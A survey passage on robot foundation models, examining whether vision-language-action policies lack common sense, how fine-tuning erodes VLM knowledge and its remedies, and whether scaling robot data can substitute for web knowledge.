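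Lin and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that reasoning is the main problem, although the figures seem to favour that view. The demonstrations contain only successful solutions to the original tasks, and at least one altered task needs a scooping movement that none of them includes. A policy may therefore push a fixed cup because it has never learned to scoop, and its behaviour alone does not show whether it failed to think of scooping or was unable to do it.

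More demonstrations of the original tasks mostly improved performance on those tasks. With 200 demonstrations of the domino task instead of 50, π0's success rate rose from 70% to 94% on the original but only from 47% to 52% on altered versions. π0 also did worse on altered versions when it controlled a real robot. In a task that involved raising the water level in a pitcher until it overflowed into a mug, it succeeded in 35% of trials on the original and 4% on altered versions.

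### When is common sense the right explanation?

To attribute a failure to missing common sense, researchers need evidence that the robot can perform the required movement in that scene, and that it succeeds once somebody supplies the missing knowledge. Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026), in *Spa-Bench*, came close to such a test on a real arm. They set up the same scene twice and asked for the same movement with different instructions. One named the object ("Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl"), and the other described it by its position relative to a toy aeroplane.

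| Policy | Object named | Object described |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 89.2% | 60.8% |
| π0.5 | 83.3% | 45.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 81.7% | 41.7% |

The descriptions also covered size, order and number. Because the scene and the movement stayed the same, lack of skill can't explain most of the difference. But some of the difference comes from unfamiliar instructions, because the direct instructions had appeared in training, whereas the descriptions combined familiar words and objects in new ways. With familiar descriptions, π0.5 succeeded 68.3% of the time, though in a different set of scenes.

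Here the policies couldn't connect a description with an object, which is only a small part of common sense. Knowing to hold a hot pan by its handle is a better example of common sense, but naming the handle in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense didn't help. That failure doesn't meet the second condition, so it may have had little to do with knowledge of hot pans. The hidden-ball task meets the condition only in part. Adding memory helped, but the improvement could have come from keeping track of one mug rather than from a general understanding that hidden objects persist.

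The clearest evidence of missing physical reasoning comes from the RoboWits planner, which failed many tasks even with perfect movements. But that planner is a VLM with no motor skills of its own, so its failures don't show what a trained policy lacks.

Lack of skill is a large part of the problem in nearly all of these studies. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) analysed failures on a real arm and found that unstable grasps and pointless repetition were common in every policy it tested, including those with relatively good scene understanding. Better common sense would have helped these robots choose what to do, but many would still have dropped objects.

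## How much of a vision-language model's knowledge reaches the robot's actions?

Four of the five policies that gripped the hot pan by the wrong part began as VLMs, and a VLM can usually answer in text that a hot pan should be held by the handle. That knowledge may have disappeared during training on robot data, or it may have survived without affecting the movements. To find out, researchers need to know what a VLM could do before it became a policy and test the policy on the same abilities.

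### RT-2: movements as text

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) turned the robot's movements into tokens by dividing the range of each continuous number in an action, such as the gripper's left-right movement, into 256 equal bins and giving each bin a token. If the range ran from −10 to +10 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. *RT-2* used two VLMs. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 128 became "128". PaLM-E didn't, so its 256 least-used tokens were reassigned to the bins. A demonstration then had the same format as any other question about a picture, with a string of numbers as the answer.

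They also kept training the model on images and text from the web alongside the demonstrations, which is called co-training. The table compares the two versions of RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier Google policy that learned from the same robot data but didn't start from a VLM.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X | RT-2 from PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
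| Symbols, such as "move coke can near 3" | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning, such as "get me a healthy snack" | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people | 20% | 53% | 43% |

RT-1 has 35 million parameters and the PaLI-X version of RT-2 has 55 billion, so size may explain some of the gap. In a fairer comparison, a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 succeeded in 9% of the tests with new objects, backgrounds and rooms when its training started from random weights, and in 42% when it started from the VLM's weights. But this gain could come from better vision in general rather than from knowledge of any particular fact. The symbol test is more direct evidence of knowledge from the web, because the robot data didn't contain the symbols.

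Knowledge from web training influenced which object RT-2 chose more than how it handled the object. As Brohan and colleagues expected, web training did not produce new movements. RT-2's robot training covered seven kinds of skill, and it did badly at wiping with a towel, folding and using tools. It also struggled to grasp objects by a particular part, such as the handle. In one test it moved to the correct pen and pushed it, and the pen rolled off the table.

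### GrinningFace: recognising an emoji

*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GrinningFace, a benchmark designed to measure how much of the VLM's knowledge fails to transfer, which the RT-2 tests didn't measure. It uses emojis, which are common on the web but almost absent from robot data. A simulated arm has to pick up a cube and place it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes in words. The policy trains on 500 demonstrations with 100 emojis and is then tested on 100 others. The movement stays the same, so poor motor skill is unlikely to explain a wrong choice of card.

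The underlying VLM, PaliGemma, recognised the emojis well. It described three at a time, and a separate program picked the description that best matched the target's official name. The choice was correct 90% of the time for the training emojis and 89% for the new ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers had already removed emojis that the VLM labelled wrongly, because they wanted to test whether a policy keeps knowledge that its VLM had.

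Their formula has the same form as S = c × e, with recognition as the choice:

overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of attempts in which the robot reaches any card, and recognition is the share of those attempts in which the card is the right one. In a simpler version on a real arm, the robot only had to move above the named emoji and close its gripper. One policy reached a card in 28 of 30 attempts and chose correctly in 20 of those 28, so its success rate was 67% (20/30). Perfect recognition would have raised this to 93% (28/30), but perfect execution would have raised it only to 71% (20/28).

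The standard policy had trained on about 913,000 robot demonstrations before it practised the emoji task. On the real arm, it reached a card in all 30 attempts but chose the right one in only 11, about as many as guessing would give (10). If a policy recognises a share k of the emojis and guesses the rest, it chooses correctly at a rate of k + (1 − k)/3. By this formula, the standard policy recognised about 5% of the new emojis, and the original VLM over 80%. The 5% is imprecise because it comes from only 30 attempts, but the simulated policy also executed well and recognised new emojis poorly.

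When Zhang, Yang and colleagues skipped the large-scale robot training and adapted the VLM directly to the emoji task, recognition in simulation rose above 90%. The robot's camera view therefore can't explain the lower recognition after that training. The VLM's knowledge was usable in that scene, and the large-scale robot training made it less usable.

### VLM4VLA: do better VLMs make better policies?

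Recognising emojis is a small part of what a VLM can do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLM4VLA* whether VLMs that are better in general also make better policies. They turned nine VLMs into policies with the same robot data and training procedure, adding fewer than 1% new parameters. This comes close to varying only a policy's prior knowledge, although the VLMs also differ in size and design.

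Starting from a VLM helped a lot. The table shows success on SimplerEnv-Bridge, a benchmark in which policies train on real demonstrations and then attempt four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. "Frozen" means training left that part of the VLM unchanged.

| VLM | Normal training | Random starting values | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 48.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 46.9% |
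| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 46.8% | 18.2% | 25.5% | 49.0% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 52.3% |

A vision-language model's score on general tests of visual understanding predicted its success as a robot policy on only one of three benchmarks. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, where the robot attempts up to five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv-Bridge and −0.19 on the longest LIBERO tasks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv-Bridge, with a 60.4% success rate. A Qwen model with 18 times as many parameters came last there, with 44.8%.

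These correlations are rough because they come from only nine models, and some of the VLMs had scores on only a few of the general tests. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 attempts, so its standard error is about five percentage points. The tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, also require little knowledge. A VLM that answers questions better may not control an arm better on such tasks, but its knowledge could still help on tasks that depend on it.

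Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried seven kinds of extra training that might prepare a VLM for robot control, including pointing to locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. On Calvin, all seven policies did slightly worse than those built on the original VLMs. Training on one set of questions about robot recordings improved the VLM's score on that subject by 60%, but the policy built on it completed an average of 3.76 tasks in a row instead of 3.86.

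#### The vision encoder

Freezing the vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network, had the largest effect. It cut Qwen2.5VL-3B's success rate on SimplerEnv-Bridge from 48.0% to 24.0%. PaliGemma did no better with a frozen encoder than when the whole model started from random values. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent words, made little difference.

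One explanation is that VLMs have seen few simulated images. To test this, the researchers trained another VLM, Qwen3VL-4B, to predict robot actions from real photographs. They then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as usual.

| Training on action data beforehand | Success with encoder frozen afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Language part only | 28.0% |
| Language part and vision encoder | 45.7% |

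Without freezing or prior action training, the policy scored 56.3%, so training the encoder on action data recovered about 63% of the drop in score. The photographs were real, so this training can't have helped by making the encoder familiar with simulated images. More likely, it helped because grasping a carrot requires different details from describing one. The action data came from the same collection as the policy's training data, so this experiment doesn't show how well the improved encoder would transfer to other robots or tasks.

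### How fine-tuning overwrites knowledge

A robot therefore needs its VLM to change, but GrinningFace suggests that changing it can make its knowledge less usable. A network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights. At each training step, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the error L, and adjusts the weight to reduce that error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. In ordinary fine-tuning on robot data, L measures only errors in the actions. If an adjustment improves a movement but makes two emojis harder to tell apart, L does not count the second effect.

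Training a model to control a robot can damage its ability to answer questions, even when the two tasks don't conflict. Suppose a model with two weights answers questions correctly when w = 1, and moves the arm correctly when w + v = 3, where v is a new weight added for control. It starts with w = 1 and v = 0, and training minimises the action error (w + v − 3)². This error depends equally on both weights, so they rise together to w = 2 and v = 1. The arm now moves correctly, but the model no longer answers questions correctly. Setting w = 1 and v = 2 would have achieved both, but training didn't favour that solution because the action error is zero in either case.

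New components can further damage the VLM's knowledge. Many VLAs add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the VLM's internal activity into continuous movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that because this network starts from random weights, the corrections it passes back to the VLM can disrupt what the VLM has already learned. Narrow data also contribute because when the scene already reveals the task, training does little to maintain the connection between words and objects.

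Fine-tuning can severely damage a model's existing abilities. In examples from *PriorVLA* (2026), a fully fine-tuned model gave unreadable answers to questions about images. Policies can also forget earlier robot tasks. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new demonstrations brought success on the new tasks to 93% but reduced success on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. Mixing in rehearsal of the earlier tasks reduced this forgetting.

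### Protecting the VLM during training

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several remedies on the real arm, with the same emoji task and the same demonstrations.

| Training method | Reached a card | Right card, of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| VLM kept out of the large-scale robot training | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Co-training | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Actions divided into bins | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
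| Latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

#### Co-training

Co-training adds the error on the old tasks to the error that training minimises. In the two-weight example, the total error becomes (w + v − 3)² + (w − 1)², which is zero only at w = 1 and v = 2. In RT-2, co-training raised success with new objects, backgrounds and rooms from 52% to 63% for the largest model, but only from 42% to 44% for the 5-billion-parameter version.

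In GrinningFace, extra training on identifying printed emojis on the robot's table improved the policy's recognition, but extra training on identifying ordinary emoji images didn't. Identifying printed emojis on the table is almost exactly what the benchmark tests, so the score of 26 out of 30 probably overstates what co-training on general web data would achieve.

#### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update keeps the VLM's original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the policy uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the correction has rank 16, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. This limits how the network can change, although a small correction can still interfere with abilities the VLM already had.

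The timing of low-rank updates seems to matter. In GrinningFace, using them only for the final emoji training improved recognition slightly, presumably because the large-scale robot training had already damaged the VLM's knowledge. Using them in both stages raised recognition above 90%, but the policy needed 20,000 training steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the standard policy. Hancock and colleagues (2025) also found that low-rank updates preserved a VLM's abilities, according to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

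#### Freezing

Freezing the whole VLM prevents forgetting completely, because w cannot change. It works in the two-weight example because v can do everything the arm needs. In a real robot, the new parts can use only the information the VLM supplies, and the vision encoder may not supply enough. When Driess and colleagues froze the VLM and trained only the action expert, the robot scored 0% at putting household items in a drawer. *PriorVLA* describes a compromise that keeps most of the VLM frozen but lets the vision encoder and some added parts adapt. The resulting model still gave coherent answers to questions about images. Some systems avoid the problem by using a general-purpose model with no robot fine-tuning.

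#### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues, who work at Physical Intelligence, let the VLM learn from actions but protect it from the new action expert. They call this knowledge insulation, and it works as follows:

- The VLM learns to predict actions as tokens, much as RT-2 did, so it still picks up the information needed for control. The tokens compress a whole chunk of movement.
- At the same time, the action expert learns to produce continuous movements from the VLM's internal activity.
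- A "stop-gradient" blocks the action expert's corrections from reaching the VLM's weights.
- The VLM also continues to train on images and text.
- When the robot runs, only the action expert produces movements, because generating tokens is slow. An earlier token-based policy needed about 0.75 seconds to generate one second of movement.

Insulated policies followed instructions better than π0 in tests on real robots. In a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The advantage was less certain on a set of DROID tasks, where insulated policies scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

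Co-training on images and text could partly replace the stop-gradient, since policies trained this way could follow instructions well even when the action expert's corrections reached the VLM. It was also particularly important when the robot had to pick out objects it had never seen. Even with both co-training and the stop-gradient, Driess and colleagues describe language following as "still far from perfect", probably because the scene often predicts the task in the robot data. Insulation can protect the VLM's knowledge, but it doesn't stop the policy from inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction.

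This method depended on predicting actions as tokens, but in GrinningFace, dividing actions into simple bins without a stop-gradient didn't help. Driess and colleagues found that simple bins worked worse than compressed tokens but better than continuous actions alone, so the type of token explains only part of the disagreement.

#### Latent actions

A latent action is a compact code for the change between video frames, such as the gripper moving towards a card. A separate model learns these codes, and the policy learns to predict them along with the exact robot commands. This is meant to help the VLM learn the general course of a movement instead of small differences between motor commands. Latent actions raised recognition to 24 out of 30 on the real arm without obviously harming execution. GrinningFace requires only simple movements, so it doesn't test whether latent actions would help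 with a difficult grasp.

### Written reasoning before acting

A policy could also use a VLM's knowledge by writing it down before moving, a method called embodied chain-of-thought. In an early example, RT-2 received the instruction "Bring me a drink", wrote a plan to pick up a can of 7up, and then produced the action numbers. In another, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. Brohan and colleagues gave no success rates for these examples.

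*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study led by Xiaomi Robotics, tested which kinds of written reasoning help a robot policy. On VLABench, a set of simulated tasks, a policy without written reasoning succeeded in 19.0% of attempts. The table shows how the success rate changed when the policy learned to write different things before acting.

| What the policy writes | Change in success (percentage points) |
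|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| General reasoning about the task | −1.0 |
| How the gripper should move | +4.1 |
| The gripper's path across the image | +4.8 |
| General reasoning and how the gripper should move | +5.2 |
| All eight types of description | +8.2 |

General reasoning helped only when combined with a description of movement. This fits the hot pan results, where naming the handle in the instruction made little difference to where the robot gripped.

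Writing before acting also gives a policy more chances to make mistakes. If it writes five statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time, and a wrong one can spoil the movement. Software generated the large-scale training descriptions, and some were inaccurate. When the researchers added pretraining on four robot datasets with such descriptions, success fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points across the VLABench categories.

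The ERVLA policy is therefore trained to produce written reasoning, but it skips this step when the robot runs. The reasoning is meant to shape what the VLM learns about movement. The table compares ERVLA with π0.5 and with a version of ERVLA trained without written reasoning.

| VLABench category | No written reasoning in training | ERVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 52.6% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
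| New categories of object | 34.8% | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| Common sense | 38.8% | 44.0% | 43.9% |
| Instructions that need interpretation | 44.2% | 58.0% | 48.2% |
| New textures | 34.0% | 47.4% | 44.9% |

The gain from written reasoning was smallest in the common-sense category, where ERVLA was also no better than π0.5. This is disappointing, because the method is intended to bring a VLM's knowledge into the robot's actions. On real robot arms, ERVLA did better than π0.5 when instructions referred to objects indirectly (42% against 31%), but slightly worse when there were distracting objects (44% against 45%). Each task had only five trials, so these differences are uncertain.

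Knowledge insulation blocks the action module's corrections from reaching the VLM, but ERVLA lets them through. ERVLA scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 76.5% for an insulated version. But the insulated version also lacked the extra task in which ERVLA's VLM predicts actions itself, and Driess and colleagues had warned that insulation makes sense only if the VLM has such a task. When the researchers removed that task from ERVLA without blocking the corrections, its score fell to 61.9%. The results are therefore clearer evidence that teaching the VLM about actions helps than that insulation hurts.

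In the same study, stronger VLMs produced better policies more consistently when training included written reasoning. A VLM's abilities may matter more when training connects them to movement, which could explain the weak correlations in VLM4VLA.

### Lost or disconnected knowledge

Researchers still don't know how much of the missing knowledge fine-tuning erases and how much survives without influencing the robot's actions. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compared VLAs with their original VLMs on questions that required no movement, and found that the VLAs did markedly worse on those that depended on knowledge. But a model could answer wrongly because it had lost the ability to express something it still represented internally. ChatVLA's developers call one form of this "spurious forgetting". In this form, robot training disrupts the links between images and words until the model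 can't describe the scene in front of it, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026).

The layers that robot training changes most differ between VLAs. *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far robot training had moved the weights of two models. In the language part of OpenVLA, the first and last layers changed most, while in π0.5 the middle layers did. Weights can change a lot without the model losing knowledge, so these measurements can't show where the forgetting happens.

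*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that VLAs can learn a series of robot tasks and keep almost all of their earlier performance if they rehearse old examples or use low-rank updates. It warns that a policy's internal representations may still become narrower, which would hurt its performance in new situations. These findings don't contradict GrinningFace, because remembering old robot tasks is different from keeping what the VLM learned from the web.

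It is also unclear how much of a VLM's physical knowledge could reach a robot's actions even if training preserved all of it. Most of the clearest evidence of transfer comes from recognition tasks, such as finding an emoji, a celebrity or a matching colour. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* points out that web data contain no record of forces or contact. A good intermediate test would be to ask a robot for "the hot pan" and see whether it reaches for the handle. Researchers could first check that the VLM can point to the handle and that the policy can grip it on request.

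## Can enough robot data take the place of common-sense knowledge?

Web knowledge only partly transfers to a robot's movements, so developers might do better to collect enough robot data to make it unnecessary. A robot that had practised with thousands of pans might grip them by the handle without knowing anything about heat. The best evidence that practice alone can replace such knowledge comes from walking robots.

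### Legged robots and domain randomisation

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by reinforcement learning in a simulation where the ground was always rigid. The policy used no camera, only measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. It had no language model and no concept of mud or snow, but the real robot walked through both, as well as thick vegetation, rubble and running water. In an underground robotics competition, the policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

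One basis of this success is domain randomisation. Developers don't try to build a single accurate simulation. They vary its physical properties at random, and training looks for the policy π that does best on average:

max_π E_{ξ∼p}[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of properties, such as the ground's friction and the robot's weight, p is the distribution they come from, and R is the total reward. Suppose each simulated walk has a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0. A robot whose gait works only at 0.8 will often fall, so training favours gaits that cope with the whole range. If a real path's friction lies within that range, the path is another sample, and nobody has to measure its friction beforehand.

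Lee and colleagues found that randomisation wasn't enough on rough ground. They made three further changes:

- The policy received a history of sensor readings instead of only the latest ones. A robot can't measure friction directly, but a foot that has just slid too far suggests that the ground is slippery.
- A "teacher" policy learned first, with exact information about the terrain that only a simulator can supply. The final policy learned through DAgger to copy the teacher from sensor readings alone, so it got plenty of practice at recovering from its own errors.
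- The software kept choosing terrain that the policy could cross about 50% to 90% of the time, so the ground became harder as the policy improved.

The robot showed some useful reactions that nobody had programmed. On flat ground it lifted its front feet about 13 centimetres. When a foot caught on a step 16.8 centimetres high, the robot raised that foot by up to 22.5 centimetres on the next swing.

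Practice on rigid ground prepared the robot for mud, probably because a robot without a camera detects mud only through slipping, sinking and drag. The simulation produced similar sensations with slippery surfaces, uneven ground and random pushes. The training therefore had to include mud's effects on the robot's body, but it didn't need to include mud itself. The robot could also climb 13.4-centimetre steps with a 10-kilogram load that the simulation had never included.

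Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would walk off a cliff if told to. Cameras and more simulated practice may be enough to fix this apparent lack of common sense. *Watch Your Step* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that crossed a 0.55-metre gap and jumped down a 0.6-metre drop, both outside its training range. It slowed down before each, although no reward had explicitly encouraged this. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot with depth vision handled terrain shapes and layouts that its developers had excluded from training. Performance can still decline beyond the training range. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025), a two-legged robot did well on hills and square steps more extreme than those in training, but slightly worse on steeper slopes and stairs.

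Walking suits this approach because the goal hardly changes. The robot has to move in a given direction without falling, and a computer can score that over millions of simulated steps. A few numbers describe most of the relevant variation in the ground. The right way to move a mug also depends on what somebody wants done with it, and there is no obvious range of numbers to sample for that. Simulators also model soft and slipping contact poorly, as Lee and colleagues point out. A walking robot can tolerate a rough approximation, but a robot folding a shirt depends on such contact throughout.

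### Data scaling laws

Manipulation policies therefore learn mostly from demonstrations on real objects. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines how many demonstrations they need, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 attempts by real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. In the most demanding experiment, policies were trained on demonstrations from up to 32 environments, each with its own bottle or mouse, and tested in eight new environments with new objects.

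The policies' shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S = βN^α

S is the score, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of environment-object pairs. The constants β and α come from fitting a curve to the results, and α is negative. If α is −0.5, for example, the robot needs four times as many pairs to halve the shortfall.

With 32 pairs, the mouse policy scored about 0.93. The researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, or 37 times as many, to cut the shortfall from about 0.07 to 0.01. Even this may be optimistic, because they fitted each curve to only six points and the formula assumes that enough data would eventually remove every error.

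Varying the objects and places mattered much more than repeating demonstrations. After about 50 demonstrations with one object in one place, more of the same barely helped. This fits the earlier finding that repeating narrow demonstrations can't rule out a wrong rule. With 50 demonstrations for each of 32 object-place pairs, policies for four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts with new objects in new places. Four people collected all the data for two of those tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon.

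However, these policies didn't learn from robot data alone, because their vision encoder had been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with this pretraining and 0.03 with random starting weights. Pretraining probably helped the encoder recognise where objects begin and end. That is much less than knowing what a mug is for, but the robot demonstrations couldn't replace it.

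Each policy also did only one task and took no instructions. At the same rate, a thousand similar tasks would require 1.6 million demonstrations, or about 500 afternoons for four people, which a large company could manage. Deciding on the thousand tasks in advance would be harder, as would getting one policy to choose the right task when somebody asks for the hot pan.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

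In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained one model to do many household tasks. They recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots working in around 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed robot arms, laboratory robots, and images and text from the web. When the robot runs, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", then produces the movements for it.

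To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of different samples, so only the number of locations changed. The robots then tried to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock homes that none of these versions had seen. Average performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes, so unfamiliar rooms probably had little to do with the remaining failures.

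The researchers also removed one source of data at a time. Performance dropped considerably without the data from other robots. Removing the web data did not significantly affect performance on the four household tasks, but it made the robot much worse at selecting kinds of objects absent from its robot data.

This comes close to isolating the effect of common-sense knowledge, since the robot data stayed the same. However, every version started as a VLM, so the researchers removed only the later web training and not the knowledge the model began with. The experiment may therefore understate how much web knowledge matters. It does suggest that data from 100 homes was enough to make a new kitchen fairly familiar to the model, but not everything people keep in kitchens. Similarly, π0.5 did worst on new kinds of object in MESA.

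### π0.7 and mixed data

Developers usually discard bad demonstrations, because a policy that learns from them will copy the mistakes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, kept them. Their training data include failures, clumsy demonstrations, attempts by earlier models and videos of people, along with labels in the prompt that describe each example:

- The prompt can name the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door".
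- It can state how long the attempt took, rate its quality from 1 to 5, and mark whether the robot made a mistake.
- It can include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the subtask.

If 40% of the demonstrations of a task are clumsy, a policy that reproduces the whole mixture will be clumsy about 40% of the time. A policy that also learns which demonstrations were clumsy can imitate only the good ones. This is why π0.7's prompt at run time specifies a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The poor examples are still useful because they cover situations that skilled operators rarely get into.

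To test labels for speed, quality and mistakes, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry demonstrations. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse demonstrations, but without them it could decline. In another experiment, removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

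Some of π0.7's knowledge comes from outside robot data, because it also starts from a vision-language model (VLM). Its subgoal images come from a separate model that learned from web images and video before training on robot data. These images were critical when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the training data contained only the reverse task.

#### Folding shirts with a different robot

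Ai and colleagues had collected shirt-folding data mainly on a small, light pair of arms. They then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with two UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had no laundry data. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6%. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and the robot completed 85.6%.

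π0.7 did more than replay its training movements. Operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped vertically with the UR5e, which suits the larger arms better. This is impressive evidence that a skill can transfer between bodies. But the operators had no chance to practise and made only about 30 attempts between them, so the comparison doesn't show that the model folds shirts as well as a person who knows the machine.

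#### Loading an air fryer

In another test, the robot had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato in the basket and close it. The researchers had collected no demonstrations of this task. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot completed only part of the task when given a single instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a model that generates the steps itself, and the robot did about as well without the person.

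A researcher named Shi recalls that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the success rate rose to 95% after about half an hour spent improving the wording of the explanation (*Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks it was never taught*, reprinted by BusinessGhana).

If that anecdote is representative, the robot already had the motor skills and failed because it lacked a usable description of the task. The result was the opposite in the hot-pan experiment, where naming the handle made little difference. The better wording for the air fryer task may have worked simply because it was closer to the phrases in the training data. The people who wrote it also knew how an air fryer works, so the system still relied on their common sense.

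#### What counts as a new task?

The company searched its data for anything resembling the air-fryer task and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some footage from the DROID dataset. It describes these as quite different from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, because in the DROID video a robot opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to putting a sweet potato in one.

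Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be certain which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that related skills may appear under other labels or in the middle of other tasks. They argue that this kind of generalisation is essentially "remixing" familiar skills, and that it makes little practical difference whether a task is entirely new or a remix.

Predicting where the robot will fail requires knowing how close a precedent it needs for each appliance. If it needs a close one, it may fail with the first appliance that has none, whereas a robot that can combine opening, placing and closing more freely should cope with most appliances. The reported success rates don't show which is the case. They often exceed 90% for familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a new robot, but a mixture of close and distant precedents could produce the same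 range.

For commercial work, developers still collect data for each application. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announces a service that lets customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the company's latest models.

### Physical common sense from physical data

Generalist AI, a company that builds robot models, argues that enough of the right data will produce common sense. People nudge a tightly packed book sideways to make room for their fingers, or put down a slipping object to get a better grip, without thinking about it, and the company calls this ability "physical commonsense". Language models learned which words and facts go together by training on huge amounts of text, so robot models might learn how forces and friction work by training on huge amounts of physical interaction.

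The company doesn't think existing data is good enough. It says that web data lacks physical contact, and that remote control is so slow and gives so little sense of touch that operators move stiffly. It therefore collects data from people using light hand-held devices that let them feel the object and react naturally. It reports that robots trained on this data have caught a slipping washer and nudged a small container away from the side of a bin to make room for the gripper.

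These are a company's claims about its own product, and it chose the examples. The essay gives no success rates for these behaviours, and people may have made similar corrections in the demonstrations. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (极客公园, 2026) describes similar evidence from a robot model called Gen1.5. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. It may have understood that any long object can push blocks, or it may have repeated the sweeping movement with whatever it was holding.

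Even if Generalist AI is right, its definition of common sense covers only part of what people mean by the term. A robot can't tell from the feel of a mug's rim that somebody is about to drink from it. It might learn to avoid the rim from enough demonstrations of people politely handing over mugs, but unless it also learned the reason, it would need similar demonstrations for cups, spoons and toothbrushes.

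### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that anyone will collect enough data soon. His editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) contrasts robots with language models. Van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, explains that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable dataset. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, such as explicit models of geometry and motion. Robots that do useful work this way can also record data as they work.

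The results for TiPToP support Goldberg, since that planning system beat π0.5 on most types of task without using any robot demonstrations. Goldberg also has a stake in this approach, since he is affiliated with Ambi Robotics, which makes sorting robots.

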